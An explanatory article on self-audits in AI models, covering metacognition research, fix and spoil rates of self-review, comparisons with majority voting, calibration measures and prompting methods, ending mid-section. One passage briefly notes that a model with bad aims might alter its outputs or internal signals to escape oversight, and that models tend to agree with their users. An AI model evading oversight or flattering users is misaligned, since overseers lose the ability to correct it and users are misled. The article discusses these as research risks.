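# Self-audits and evidence-responsive reasoning in AI models

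## What it means for an AI model to audit and revise its reasoning

A self-audit is a check that a language model makes of its own answer, reasoning or conduct, either during a task or afterwards. Researchers study self-audits as part of a wider effort to design models that check their own reasoning, change both their conclusions and their stated reasons when new evidence arrives, and stop or try something else when the reasoning is going badly. Much of the vocabulary comes from the psychology of human thinking.

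Medical diagnosis shows roughly what it takes for a model to audit and revise its reasoning. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to help a doctor with a 58-year-old man who has chest pain after a heavy meal. His heart tracing looks normal, and so does a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. The model proposes acid reflux, citing the meal, the tracing and the blood test. Three hours later, a second troponin result comes back well above normal.

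A good response to that result takes three abilities. The first is auditing the earlier reasoning. Troponin takes some hours to rise, so a normal result from a sample taken soon after the pain began was weak evidence against a heart attack, but the model had treated it as strong. The second is updating both the conclusion and the rationale (the reasons a model states for a conclusion). A heart attack should move to the top of the list, but if the model now writes "probable heart attack" and still lists the first blood test as reassuring, the doctor gets a conclusion that conflicts with the reasons given for it. The third is pausing or reframing. A clot in the lungs or an inflamed heart muscle can also raise troponin, and these conditions need different treatment. The model had been trying to identify which harmless cause fits the pain. It should now try to identify which dangerous cause is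 responsible and which test would distinguish the candidates, and it may do best to pause and request that test.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. It might notice the mistake about timing but keep its diagnosis. Or it might switch diagnosis immediately because the newest message suggested a different one, without checking anything. It would then switch just as readily if the laboratory had mixed up two patients' samples.

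### How a language model comes to write its reasoning

Starting from the user's prompt, a language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word), adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, a group of psychologists and computer scientists, point out in their 2026 opinion article *Imagining and building wise machines* that the model predicts each step from the text so far without an explicit plan, and that while producing a token it passes nothing from its later layers back to earlier ones. They grant that models still do some planning, for instance when rhyming a poem, but they think this design may help explain why models have difficulty reflecting on and regulating their own reasoning.

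A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Each token goes back into the model's input, so earlier steps affect later ones. The model can therefore audit its reasoning within the chain of thought, by rereading an earlier step and writing that it is wrong. At first, people elicited chains of thought by asking for them in the prompt. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

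Much of that training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score often depends only on whether the final answer is right. This is a good way to get right answers but a less direct way to get good checking, because a model can score well for the wrong reasons. Johnson and colleagues make the general point that training on outputs selects for sound strategies only indirectly.

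### Monitoring and control

Modern psychological research on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, began with John Flavell's 1979 article *Metacognition and Cognitive Monitoring*. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, proposed the framework that AI researchers borrow most often. It splits mental activity into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a model of how the task is going. When a student learns vocabulary, the memorising happens at the object level and the judgment "I know this one now" at the meta level.

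Nelson and Narens distinguish two relations between the levels, monitoring and control, by the direction in which information flows. In monitoring, information flows up from the task to the meta level's representation of it. In control, information flows down to start, continue or end an activity. Either can exist without the other. They call a mechanism that monitors without control "spylike", and give the example of a time traveller who may observe history but not change it. A language model that reports 40% confidence in an answer, then delivers it without adding a caveat or checking it again, is similar. An example of control without monitoring would be a program that forces every answer through three rewrites, even if the answer is already good.

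In Nelson and Narens's framework, a learner stops studying when their judged mastery reaches the level they want, so a monitoring error that overestimates mastery ends study too soon, however well the control mechanism works. They report an experiment in which college students studied items at their own pace and were told to stay on each one until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. The students recalled 49% on the test, though they had only one study session per item, and Nelson and Narens left open how much motivation mattered. Ease is one source of overestimates. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* entry explains that information that comes easily is often correct, but in hurried reasoning the same feeling of ease produces an illusion of being right.

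Applying this vocabulary to machines does not imply that they are conscious. A thermostat takes a reading and acts on it, but people don't generally consider it conscious. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) explicitly describes a functional capacity and makes no claim about awareness or human-like access to mental states. Nelson and Narens were wary of introspection even in people. They compared it to a telescope, which an early astronomer might trust as a perfect view of the sky but which a student of optics would test to learn where it distorts. A model's account of its own reasoning calls for at least as much caution.

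Ji and colleagues also hold that tracking an internal state counts as metacognition only if the system can use what it tracks to evaluate or steer its work, a condition that many systems fail. They write the process as a chain, u → z → a → h. Here u is an intermediate product, such as a draft, a confidence estimate or a retrieved document; z is a signal that the system derives from u about how the work stands; a is an action that a control policy picks in response, such as revising, searching or declining to answer; and h is the state that the system carries into its next step. The process can fail because z has little to do with whether the answer is right, or because the policy responds to a sound signal with a useless action. On this account, a model that goes over its answer five times without ever changing its estimate of what remains to be done is rewriting the answer rather than reflecting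 on it.

*Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) finds that the largest advances so far have been in detecting errors, and that there is very little work on control in the psychologists' sense, which means deciding how much effort a problem deserves and whether to go on with it. The paper also warns that accurate detection need not improve the final answers. For example, a doctor who learns that a diagnosis of reflux is wrong still doesn't know the right one. Imprecise detection can still be useful if a flagged answer only triggers a competent second check. The paper describes a system for turning word problems into equations that used its error flags to call in a more powerful model. Fewer than half of the answers it flagged were wrong (a precision of 0.488), but it reached an overall accuracy of 0.877.

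### Where the correction comes from

That system had help, and "self-correction" is ambiguous because people use it for revision both with and without help. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its own output without any information from outside the model. External feedback is information from outside the model, such as a test result, a retrieved document, or another model's evaluation.

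The diagnosis involves both. The model needs only the patient's notes and what it learned in training to notice that it gave too much weight to an early blood test, so it could have noticed this before the second result arrived. The second result is external feedback, which the model could not have obtained by rereading the notes.

External feedback should help a model correct its mistakes because it adds information. Intrinsic self-correction is harder to explain, since the model that made the mistake has to judge it using the same information. It can work when checking an answer is easier than finding one, as multiplying two factors is easier than finding them, or when the first attempt missed something the model can retrieve on a second look. If the model is wrong about how troponin behaves, for example, it will probably be wrong again on review. Ji and colleagues read the existing work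 as showing that self-correction is fragile and often depends on prompts, separate checking programs or other scaffolding around the model. A claim that a model "corrects itself" therefore means little unless we know what information the model received between its first and second answers.

### A word with many uses

"Metacognition" has no settled meaning either. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 survey of research on large language models (LLMs), found no clear definition. Researchers often use the word for plain reflection and revision, where a model reviews its output and tries again, but the survey concludes that this usage only loosely fits the term's meaning in psychology. Some define metacognition as a model's ability to evaluate its competence from its internal representations. Others define it as assessing whether the model knows something. One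 group uses "metacognitive confidence" to mean the model's belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. A stricter proposal, called "meta-reflection", requires a model to maintain its performance by changing strategy when the task changes and the old strategy would have failed. The change in strategy must also leave observable signs.

These definitions describe different abilities, and a model could pass one test and fail the rest. Liu and colleagues cover all of them, which is reasonable for a survey, but it means that a finding about "metacognition" in one study can't be applied to another without checking what each one measured. Even confidence can be assessed in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right, while metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives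 90% confidence for every answer and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated but has no metacognitive sensitivity, so its confidence can't help it decide which answers to recheck.

The evidence on whether models have metacognition is mixed. In their survey, Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which models used knowledge of their own likely answers in a game, and others in which models reported on and partly controlled their own internal activity. On a few tasks, such as predicting the results of American football games, some commercial models separated their right answers from their wrong ones better than people did, though these experiments often had fewer than 50 examples. The survey also covers work by Cash and colleagues in which models were mostly overconfident and, unlike the human participants, had trouble adjusting their confidence afterward to reflect how they had done.

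Some researchers argue that models have no real metacognition to measure because they only reproduce patterns of reflective writing from their training data. This matters less in practice, since a doctor using the model still benefits if its imitation of checking finds real errors. The imitation might fail on unfamiliar cases, where checking is most needed, but researchers can test that directly with experiments.

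### The case for building it

Johnson and colleagues make the most developed argument for the goal. They think AI systems have become smart faster than they have become wise. By wisdom they mean a set of strategies for problems that are hard to solve by calculation, for example because values conflict or the situation is unprecedented. They give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague when she realises that he knows more about a patient's history than she does. Her medical skill belongs to the object level, and they admire how she manages it. She seeks the information she lacks, settles the conflict between "trust your judgment" and "trust people who know more", and would check whether the result made sense.

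Johnson and colleagues expect four benefits from machines that could monitor their own reasoning. The first is robustness, because such a system would notice when it used wildly different strategies on similar cases and would lower its confidence in novel cases. Cooperation should also improve, since working with others requires knowing what they can do and how far to believe them, and a machine could easily overestimate its human partners. Safety would benefit because a system with well-calibrated confidence and an accurate view of its weaknesses could anticipate its failures. They also suggest that, because people disagree so much about values, giving machines ways to reason well about conflicting values may be more promising than fixing the "right" values in advance.

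Johnson and colleagues are rightly cautious about the remaining benefit, explainability. If people explain their decisions by reporting what they observed in themselves, then better self-monitoring should help machines give more truthful explanations. But some psychologists think people mostly infer their reasons afterwards from what they did. If so, better metacognition would make machines' explanations more useful but not more truthful. Johnson and colleagues cite work suggesting that current models make up their insight into themselves.

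This case comes from an opinion article that reasons by analogy from people and reports no experiment in which a wiser machine turned out safer. The article is also mainly about something broader than self-audits. It distinguishes weighing perspectives in messy social problems from checking reasoning on tasks with clear right answers, and most experiments on self-correction concern the second. A model's success at catching its mistakes in algebra doesn't show that it has learned when to defer to a junior colleague.

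A narrower argument concerns research that people do with AI help. AI developers plan to use AI systems in work on alignment, the problem of getting such systems to pursue the goals people intend. Conceptual questions in that field have no known answers to check against. A model can read several hundred papers and write a synthesis that reads well but is wrong at the crucial step, and a reader who has not read the same papers is unlikely to notice. Models also tend to agree with their users, so the error is likely to fit what the user already believes. If models get better at complicated reasoning without getting better at finding their own mistakes, people will accept more and more work that they cannot check, which can cause harm even if nobody is deceiving anyone. It would help if models tracked which claims rest on which others and flagged the places where an argument assumes what it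 ought to show.

The obvious objection is that these skills make a model more capable in general. A system that catches its own errors can take on longer and harder tasks, including building more powerful AI, which is what worries people in the first place. Self-monitoring also doesn't give a system good aims. A system with bad aims would pursue them more consistently, and Liu and colleagues note that it might alter its outputs or internal signals to escape oversight.

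One answer concedes nearly all of this. Companies will work on self-checking whatever safety researchers prefer, because reliability sells, so only the order in which abilities arrive is still open to influence. It is probably better for error-catching to develop ahead of other capabilities than to lag behind them. Self-monitoring can't be the only safeguard against bad aims, but it can steady a system whose aims are mostly good by catching the occasional action that goes against the rest of its training. Johnson and colleagues argue along similar lines. They admit that building wise machines would add risk if the alternative were to halt AI progress altogether, but argue that it is clearly preferable to the present course of rapidly advancing capabilities without metacognition. Someone who believes a halt is achievable therefore has no reason to be persuaded. Both answers also assume that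 self-checking works, meaning that a model reviewing its own answers will correct more of them than it spoils.

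## Measuring whether a self-audit helps

Finding out whether a review corrects more answers than it spoils requires grading each answer before and after the review by the same rule. The fix rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the review makes right, and the spoil rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. This grading is worth planning before building the reviewer, because the two rates usually can't be reconstructed from the final scores.

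Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, studied 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two of them gave these results on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions:

| Model | Stayed right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Stayed wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 2,767 | 40 | 96 | 367 | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2,762 | 159 | 122 | 227 | −1.1 points |

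Llama fixed 122 of its 349 wrong answers (35.0%), while Olmo fixed only 20.7% of its own. But Llama also changed 5.4% of its 2,921 right answers to wrong ones, compared with 1.4% for Olmo. Comparing only the fix rates would favor Llama, even though its reviews ruined more answers (about 158) than they fixed.

### The gain and the break-even point

Call the initial accuracy a, the fix rate r and the spoil rate b. Out of N questions, (1 − a)N start out wrong, and the review fixes r(1 − a)N of them. The other aN start out right, and the review spoils abN. Subtracting the losses from the wins and dividing by N gives the change in accuracy:

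gain = (1 − a)r − ab

The review breaks even when (1 − a)r = ab, or equivalently when

r/b = a/(1 − a)

Suppose a reviewer fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. If the model starts at 60% accuracy, then out of 100 answers the reviewer fixes 12 of the 40 wrong ones and spoils 6 of the 60 right ones, which raises accuracy to 66%. If the model starts at 90%, the same reviewer fixes 3 of the 10 wrong answers and spoils 9 of the 90 right ones, which lowers accuracy to 84%. At a starting accuracy of 75%, the review produces no net change.

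Better models need more careful reviewers because a model that is nearly always right leaves few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. To break even, the fix rate must be 3 times the spoil rate at 75% accuracy, 9 times at 90% and 19 times at 95%. As Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption*, a reviewer of a model with 95% accuracy lowers accuracy if it spoils more than one right answer in 19, even if it fixes every error.

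The example holds r and b fixed as the model improves, but both may change. A better model may be less likely to spoil its right answers. It may also fix a smaller share of its errors, because the remaining ones are harder to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found some support for the second effect with three older models on grade-school maths problems. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate at 94%, fixed 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku fixed 26.8% and 29.1%. But DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, so its true fix rate could plausibly be between 6% and 35%.

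The rates also depend on the setup, including the models and the mix of questions. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions by another open model, Mistral, to 500 arithmetic problems that Llama had already tried. Llama fixed 32 answers and spoiled 114, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, Mistral fixed 263 answers and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. In one of Reitich's tests, rates measured on a mixture of simple and complex problems predicted accuracy on a similar mixture to within 0.8 points on average, but the predictions were off by about 7 points when the test contained a single level of complexity. Researchers should therefore measure r and b with the prompt they plan to use and on questions like those they expect.

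They should also keep the graded answers from both rounds, because the totals don't show how many answers the review fixed and how many it spoiled. Reitich uses a result from Huang and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the review could have fixed none and spoiled eight, or fixed all nine and spoiled 17. An unchanged total also needs explaining. Zhang found that Olmo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after review because the procedure had kept essentially every first answer, often by default when the model gave no clear verdict.

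### How tests flatter the reviewer

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research on self-correction up to May 2024 and found that many positive results came from unfair tests. Most reasoning models are newer than the survey, but the same testing errors are easy to make with any model.

One error is to let the answer key decide when the model stops revising. A prompting method called RCI revised an answer only if the key showed it was wrong. Nobody has the key in real use. Because right answers are never revised, the spoil rate is zero and the gain becomes (1 − a)r, which can't be negative however bad the reviewer is. The model also gets extra guesses. On a question with four options, a model that checks nothing but never repeats an answer will be right by the fourth try. In one experiment with a method called Reflexion, the feedback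 told the model whether its answer matched the key.

Another error is to start from a weak first prompt. Self-Refine is a well-known method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output. It used unsuitable instructions or examples for some first attempts, including examples with wrong labels, but suitable ones for the revision. Studies of removing harmful content often didn't ask for a harmless response the first time. One more sentence in the first prompt might have achieved the improvement attributed to the revision.

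Kamoi and colleagues apply the same standard to tools. If a model may search the web while reviewing its answer, it should also be allowed to search while writing the first one. Otherwise, the experiment can't show that reviewing improved on the best available first answer, though it can still show that the whole system beats another system. They treat code interpreters differently because a model can't easily use one to improve its first answer directly.

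A very large gain is a reason to check the starting score. Zhang's largest gain on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, came from Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 17.4% to 43.0%. In Mirzaei's *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), a model with less than a fifth as many parameters scored 72% on a sample of the same problems when it wrote a chain of thought. Zhang's procedure probably gave the model too little room to reason on its first attempt. If so, the second attempt may have helped mainly by giving it more room.

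Grading can create false corrections too. If the grader can't read the first answer and the model then repeats it in a readable form, the grader counts a correction even though the reasoning didn't change. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) therefore recommends separating changes of format from changes of content. A test can also be unfair to self-correction if the review prompts are weak, so Kamoi and colleagues ask researchers who report negative results to show that they used strong ones.

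### Why majority voting is the fair comparison

The survey's remaining error concerns computation. Self-Refine with three rounds makes seven calls to the model: one for the answer, then a critique and a rewrite in each round. If the result beats a single answer, the critique may have helped, or the gain may come only from the extra computation. The same seven calls could instead produce seven separate answers.

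Self-consistency, the simplest way to use separate attempts, samples several answers to the same question and returns the most common one. Correct answers tend to agree, while wrong ones tend to differ. If a model gets a question right in only 40% of attempts, voting will usually return the right answer when the wrong answers are all different, but not when they all repeat one mistake. Voting doesn't require the model to critique or judge its own work. So if a review can't improve accuracy more than voting does with the same compute, the model would have done better to start the problem again than to reread its answer.

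For each question, Mirzaei had the model write 16 independent solutions, then drew repeatedly from that pool to calculate the accuracy of voting at every budget from one answer to 16. Mirzaei then counted all the text that each rival method generated, including critiques and discarded drafts, and compared the method with voting that used the same amount of text. Across 36 comparisons, using models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on two maths benchmarks, no method reliably beat voting, and in ten comparisons the rival method was reliably worse. On GSM8K, for example, a debate between three copies of the 3-billion-parameter model reached 86.7%, compared with 83.3% for a single answer and 89.0% for voting with the same amount of text.

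One of Mirzaei's tests isolates the model's judgment. The model wrote eight solutions and picked the best, and Mirzaei compared its pick with the most common answer among the eight. On the harder benchmark, the 3-billion-parameter model's picks scored 52.0%, while the most common answers scored 69.3%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 71.3% and 72.7%, a difference too small to show which method was better.

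It isn't obvious whether a comparison at equal compute should count only the text a model generates or also the text it reads. A reviewer may read much more than it writes, because it goes back over long solutions. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), the equal-compute baseline for a program that checked proofs step by step was a vote among eight solutions if only generated text counted, and among 19 if text the model read also counted. It is best to report results under both counts.

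Two papers report better results from refinement than from voting alone. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had models critique and correct each of eight solutions before voting. A small model scored 58.0% this way, compared with 29.4% for an ordinary vote among eight. But each refined solution took 12 further calls, so the main comparison matched the number of solutions while computation differed by far more than a factor of eight in calls alone. The paper reports the extra computation separately. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) challenges voting more directly, claiming that successive refinement beats it at matched computation on larger open models. Mirzaei tested only mathematics, on models of at most 7 billion parameters, so that result supports voting as the baseline but can't establish that reviews always lose to it.

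Voting needs answers that a program can match, which rules out most essays and treatment plans. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, for models of about a billion parameters or fewer, voting only on the questions where it helped would usually have beaten voting on every question, with less than a third of the computation. The comparison should therefore also include a single careful answer. Researchers also need to save the answers themselves. If four of nine answers are right, the vote succeeds when the five wrong answers all differ and fails when they all agree, but a log that records only "right" or "wrong" looks the same in both cases. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) analyses this problem in detail.

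If a different model does the reviewing, the comparison should include that model working alone. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) let stronger models overrule a weaker model's majority vote on competition maths. This raised the weakest model's accuracy at some settings, but a majority vote among the stronger model's own eight answers was more accurate than the combination every time. Before building a reviewer, it is also useful to know how much it could gain by choosing among existing answers. Across Ma and Zhang's three models, the majority vote was right 78.4% of the time and the right answer appeared among the 16 samples 87.7% of the time, so even a perfect chooser would gain only about nine points.

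The test also needs enough questions. With 150 questions per benchmark, Mirzaei could typically detect only differences of at least five or six points. A test that small would probably have missed Llama-3.1-70B's 1.1-point loss on BoolQ.

### Detecting, locating and repairing errors

A review has to detect an error, locate it, and repair it, and a net gain doesn't show which of these steps worked. In the hospital example from the introduction, the steps are noticing that something is wrong with the diagnosis of reflux, tracing the trouble to the early blood test, and arriving at the right diagnosis. Kamoi and colleagues recommend scoring the feedback directly, for instance by how accurately it detects errors, because they found that models could usually revise well once they had reliable feedback.

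Li tested these abilities separately, giving each model only its own wrong answers:

| Model | Errors detected | Fixed when asked to check | Fixed with the model's own guess at the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 17 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 137 of 168 | 45 of 168 | 26 of 168 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 15 of 148 | 43 of 148 | 19 of 148 |

Claude detected about a tenth of its errors but fixed more than a quarter of them. This can happen because Li asked for a correction whether or not the model had spotted an error, and a model can happen to reach the right answer by solving the problem again. Li concludes that location hints hurt all three models, but in the table DeepSeek did slightly better with them. Nobody checked whether the hints pointed to the right step, so the experiment can't distinguish a wrong location from a failed repair. Location needs its own score,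 such as how often the model names the step that a human marked as the first wrong one. Even a correct location won't always show much about repair. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) observes that a model restarting from the last correct step needs only the abilities it used to write the original solution.

The larger gap in Li's test is that it contained no right answers. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors, but a program that called everything wrong would detect 100%. To judge a detector, we need its hit rate (the share of wrong answers it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of right answers it flags). *The Calibration Floor* includes both in the gain formula:

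gain = (1 − a) × hit rate × r − a × false-alarm rate × b

Here r and b are the fix and spoil rates among the flagged answers. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the earlier reviewer, with r = 0.30 and b = 0.10, lowered accuracy by six points when it reviewed everything. Suppose it now reviews only flagged answers, and the detector flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. If r and b stay the same, accuracy rises by 0.024 − 0.009 = 0.015, or 1.5 points, so better detection makes the review useful even though the reviewer is no better at fixing answers.

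They may not stay the same, though. An answer can be easy to recognise as wrong even if the model can't fix it. Zhang therefore compares selective review with both reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, reviewing everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while a trained selector raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on a test of causal reasoning, reviewing everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the selector left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these selector results exploratory because the records don't fully establish that the test was independent of the training.

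### Calibration and discrimination

A detector often relies on the model's confidence. For that purpose, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (called discrimination or metacognitive sensitivity) matters more than calibration.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A states 80% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Model B states 99% for each right answer and 90% for each wrong one. It discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, since the answers it gives 90% are never right. Now suppose we use the reviewer that fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. Model A's confidence doesn't show which answers to review, so we must review either none or all of them, and reviewing all fixes six and spoils eight. With Model B, we can review only the answers below 95%, which fixes six and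 spoils none. We could also repair Model B's calibration by relabelling its two confidence levels, but no relabelling would show which of Model A's answers are wrong.

Calibration still matters to a person who takes the number at face value. A doctor who reads "90%" beside one of Model B's wrong answers will probably act on that answer. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right, and averaging the gaps. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one.

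*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured AUROC for four models on trivia questions, using the probability each model assigned to its answer as its confidence. The least accurate model (47.8%) had the highest AUROC (0.847), and the most accurate (62.7%) had the lowest (0.760). An earlier version of the paper reported a perfect inverse ranking between accuracy and a related measure, but this disappeared after Cacioli corrected the grading. The automatic grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because it failed to recognise correct answers inside longer sentences. Grading errors like these can also distort fix and spoil rates.

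A model's discrimination may look good partly because the task is easy for it. Psychologists adjust for this with metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′/d′). In a task with two options, such as deciding whether a faint tone was present, d′ measures how well someone tells the options apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same pattern of confidence. A ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the information behind the decision, and a ratio below 1 means that it uses only some of that information. The ratio can exceed 1 if confidence carries information that the decision didn't use.

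The ratio doesn't apply to open-ended questions, because the model isn't choosing between two options and there is no ordinary d′ to divide by. Cacioli used it in an earlier version and then withdrew it, because forcing such data into the formula pushes the ratio towards 1 regardless of the model. The replacement measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right knowing the model's confidence removes. On the trivia questions, it ranged from 15% to 30%. It ranked the models in the same order as the accuracy they gained from declining to answer when their confidence was low, though there were only four models.

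## Asking a model to check its own answer

The simplest self-audit uses only further prompting, with no extra training or tools. Usually, the model answers the question, then receives a second prompt containing the question and its answer, and writes a critique. A third prompt adds the critique, and the model writes its final answer. Shorter versions combine the critique and revision in one reply, while longer ones repeat both for several rounds.

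In the hospital example, the critique might question the early blood test, and the revision would put a heart attack back on the list of possible diagnoses. This is intrinsic self-correction, because the model receives no new information before revising its answer.

If the second prompt is "Find the mistakes in this answer", it implies that there are some, so the model is likely to come up with some. A prompt that accepts "no errors found" makes it easier for the model to leave a correct answer unchanged. Some prompts also forbid the model to give a new answer while checking. Without that rule, the model can solve the problem again instead of checking the first attempt, and readers can't tell from the final answer which it did.

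### Four kinds of prompt

The simplest prompt just asks the model to review its answer. Li used "Please verify your previous solution and correct any errors" and told the model to check each step carefully. The model has to work out what a check involves. This prompt produced the fix rates of 17% to 29% reported in the previous section.

Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) asks a model to critique its answer in its own words, then rewrite it, and repeats the cycle. An open-ended critique can raise any kind of problem, but it can also be too vague to act on. Madaan and colleagues reported that rewriting improved the outputs, but Kamoi and colleagues found that some of the prompts used to produce the initial answers were weak.

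Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues proposed the same year, replaces the free critique with specific questions. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the facts in it, answers them, and revises the draft. For the reflux diagnosis, one question might be "How many hours after a heart attack begins does troponin rise?" A narrow question like this may bring out a fact that the model could recall but didn't use in its draft. The method can't help if none of the questions cover timing. Dhuliawala and colleagues reported that it reduced hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

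The most elaborate prompts are in *Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026), which borrows a three-phase account of self-regulation from the psychologist Ann Brown. The prompt tells the model to plan its approach, monitor its steps for errors as it works, and evaluate the result, all in a single reply. Because there is no separate first answer to grade, the experiment compares accuracy across prompts and can't measure fix and spoil rates.

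The results depended on the model. Llama-3-8B, which has no special training in reasoning, scored 80.7% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K with a plain prompt and 69.6% with the three phases. Elenjical and colleagues suspect that following the format interfered with the mathematics. On CorrectBench, a test of finding and correcting errors, the phases raised the same model's score from 52.9% to 68.1%, but it scored 75.0% when simply asked to think step by step. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, scored 91.7% on GSM8K both with and without the phases. On CorrectBench it scored 82.6% with the phases and 82.2% with the step-by-step prompt.

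Elenjical and colleagues also claim a threefold increase in successful self-correction, based on volunteers who read Qwen's reasoning and recorded what happened after each mistake. With the three phases, the model recovered from 12 of 24 errors, compared with 7 of 43 for three simpler prompts combined. Those are small numbers, and each prompt produced its own errors, so some sets may have been easier to fix than others. The volunteers also judged the three-phase reasoning more trustworthy in 84% of comparisons, excluding ties. Qwen's benchmark scores with the three phases were very close to its scores with step-by-step prompting, so visible self-checking may make people trust a model more than its accuracy warrants.

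### The 2023 setback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own answers to reasoning problems without outside help, and some became less accurate. Early reports had made self-review look like an easy way to improve almost any answer. The paper used the same three turns of answer, critique and revision, but its critique prompt contained no hints about the right answer or about what a good answer should include. The previous section's example of GPT-4 losing eight right answers comes from this paper.

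The obvious explanation is that the models couldn't tell whether their first answers were right. In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing evidence that models could correct their answers when prompted to give themselves feedback, except on tasks exceptionally suited to it.

### Where a second look helps

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on six benchmarks chosen so that reviewing an answer could improve it.

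The first benchmark was Boolean satisfiability (SAT). The model gets a list of conditions such as "x1 is true or x2 is false" and must set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. One puzzle has 19 variables and 40 conditions, so there are 524,288 possible settings, but checking one setting only means going through 40 short conditions. The second was BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), which has 23 difficult reasoning tasks with short or multiple-choice answers. The third was the multiple-choice, text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level academic questions. The other three were word games. In Wordle and Hangman the model guesses a hidden word, and in Codenames it gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to three target words and away from three decoys.

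The prompts differed by task. For SAT, a single review prompt told the model to act as a strict verifier, check the conditions one by one, and either confirm the solution or correct it. In Wordle and Hangman, the review prompt attributed the guess to "another player" and let the model accept or replace it. BBEH and HLE used separate critique and revision prompts. The BBEH critique prompt told the model not to assume that the answer was right or that it was wrong, to flag only specific mistakes, and to write "No errors found" if there were none. The HLE critique prompt only told the model to identify flaws.

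The table gives each score before and after review. Wordle scores run from 0 to 1 and Codenames scores go up to 3. The rest are percentages.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice | Wordle | Hangman | Codenames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 0.018 → 0.003 | 34.2 → 35.8 | 1.178 → 1.215 |
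| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 0.307 → 0.365 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 0.990 → 0.889 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 0.039 → 0.060 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 0.950 → 1.030 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 0.088 → 0.275 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 1.198 → 1.289 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 0.423 → 0.437 | 55.8 → 58.3 | 1.890 → 2.068 |

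"Gemini Pro" refers to two models because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through the study, and Stav and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for HLE, Wordle and Hangman.

Scores rose in 31 of the 35 comparisons, and 19 of the gains were statistically significant. This is much better than the 2023 result would suggest. The gains were most consistent on SAT, where review produced a net reduction of at least 46% in each model's errors, counting the correct answers it changed to wrong ones.

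### What the totals hide

Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 18 points on SAT and lost half a point on multiple-choice BBEH. The gain formula from the previous section shows that the review affected the BBEH answers more than the half-point loss suggests.

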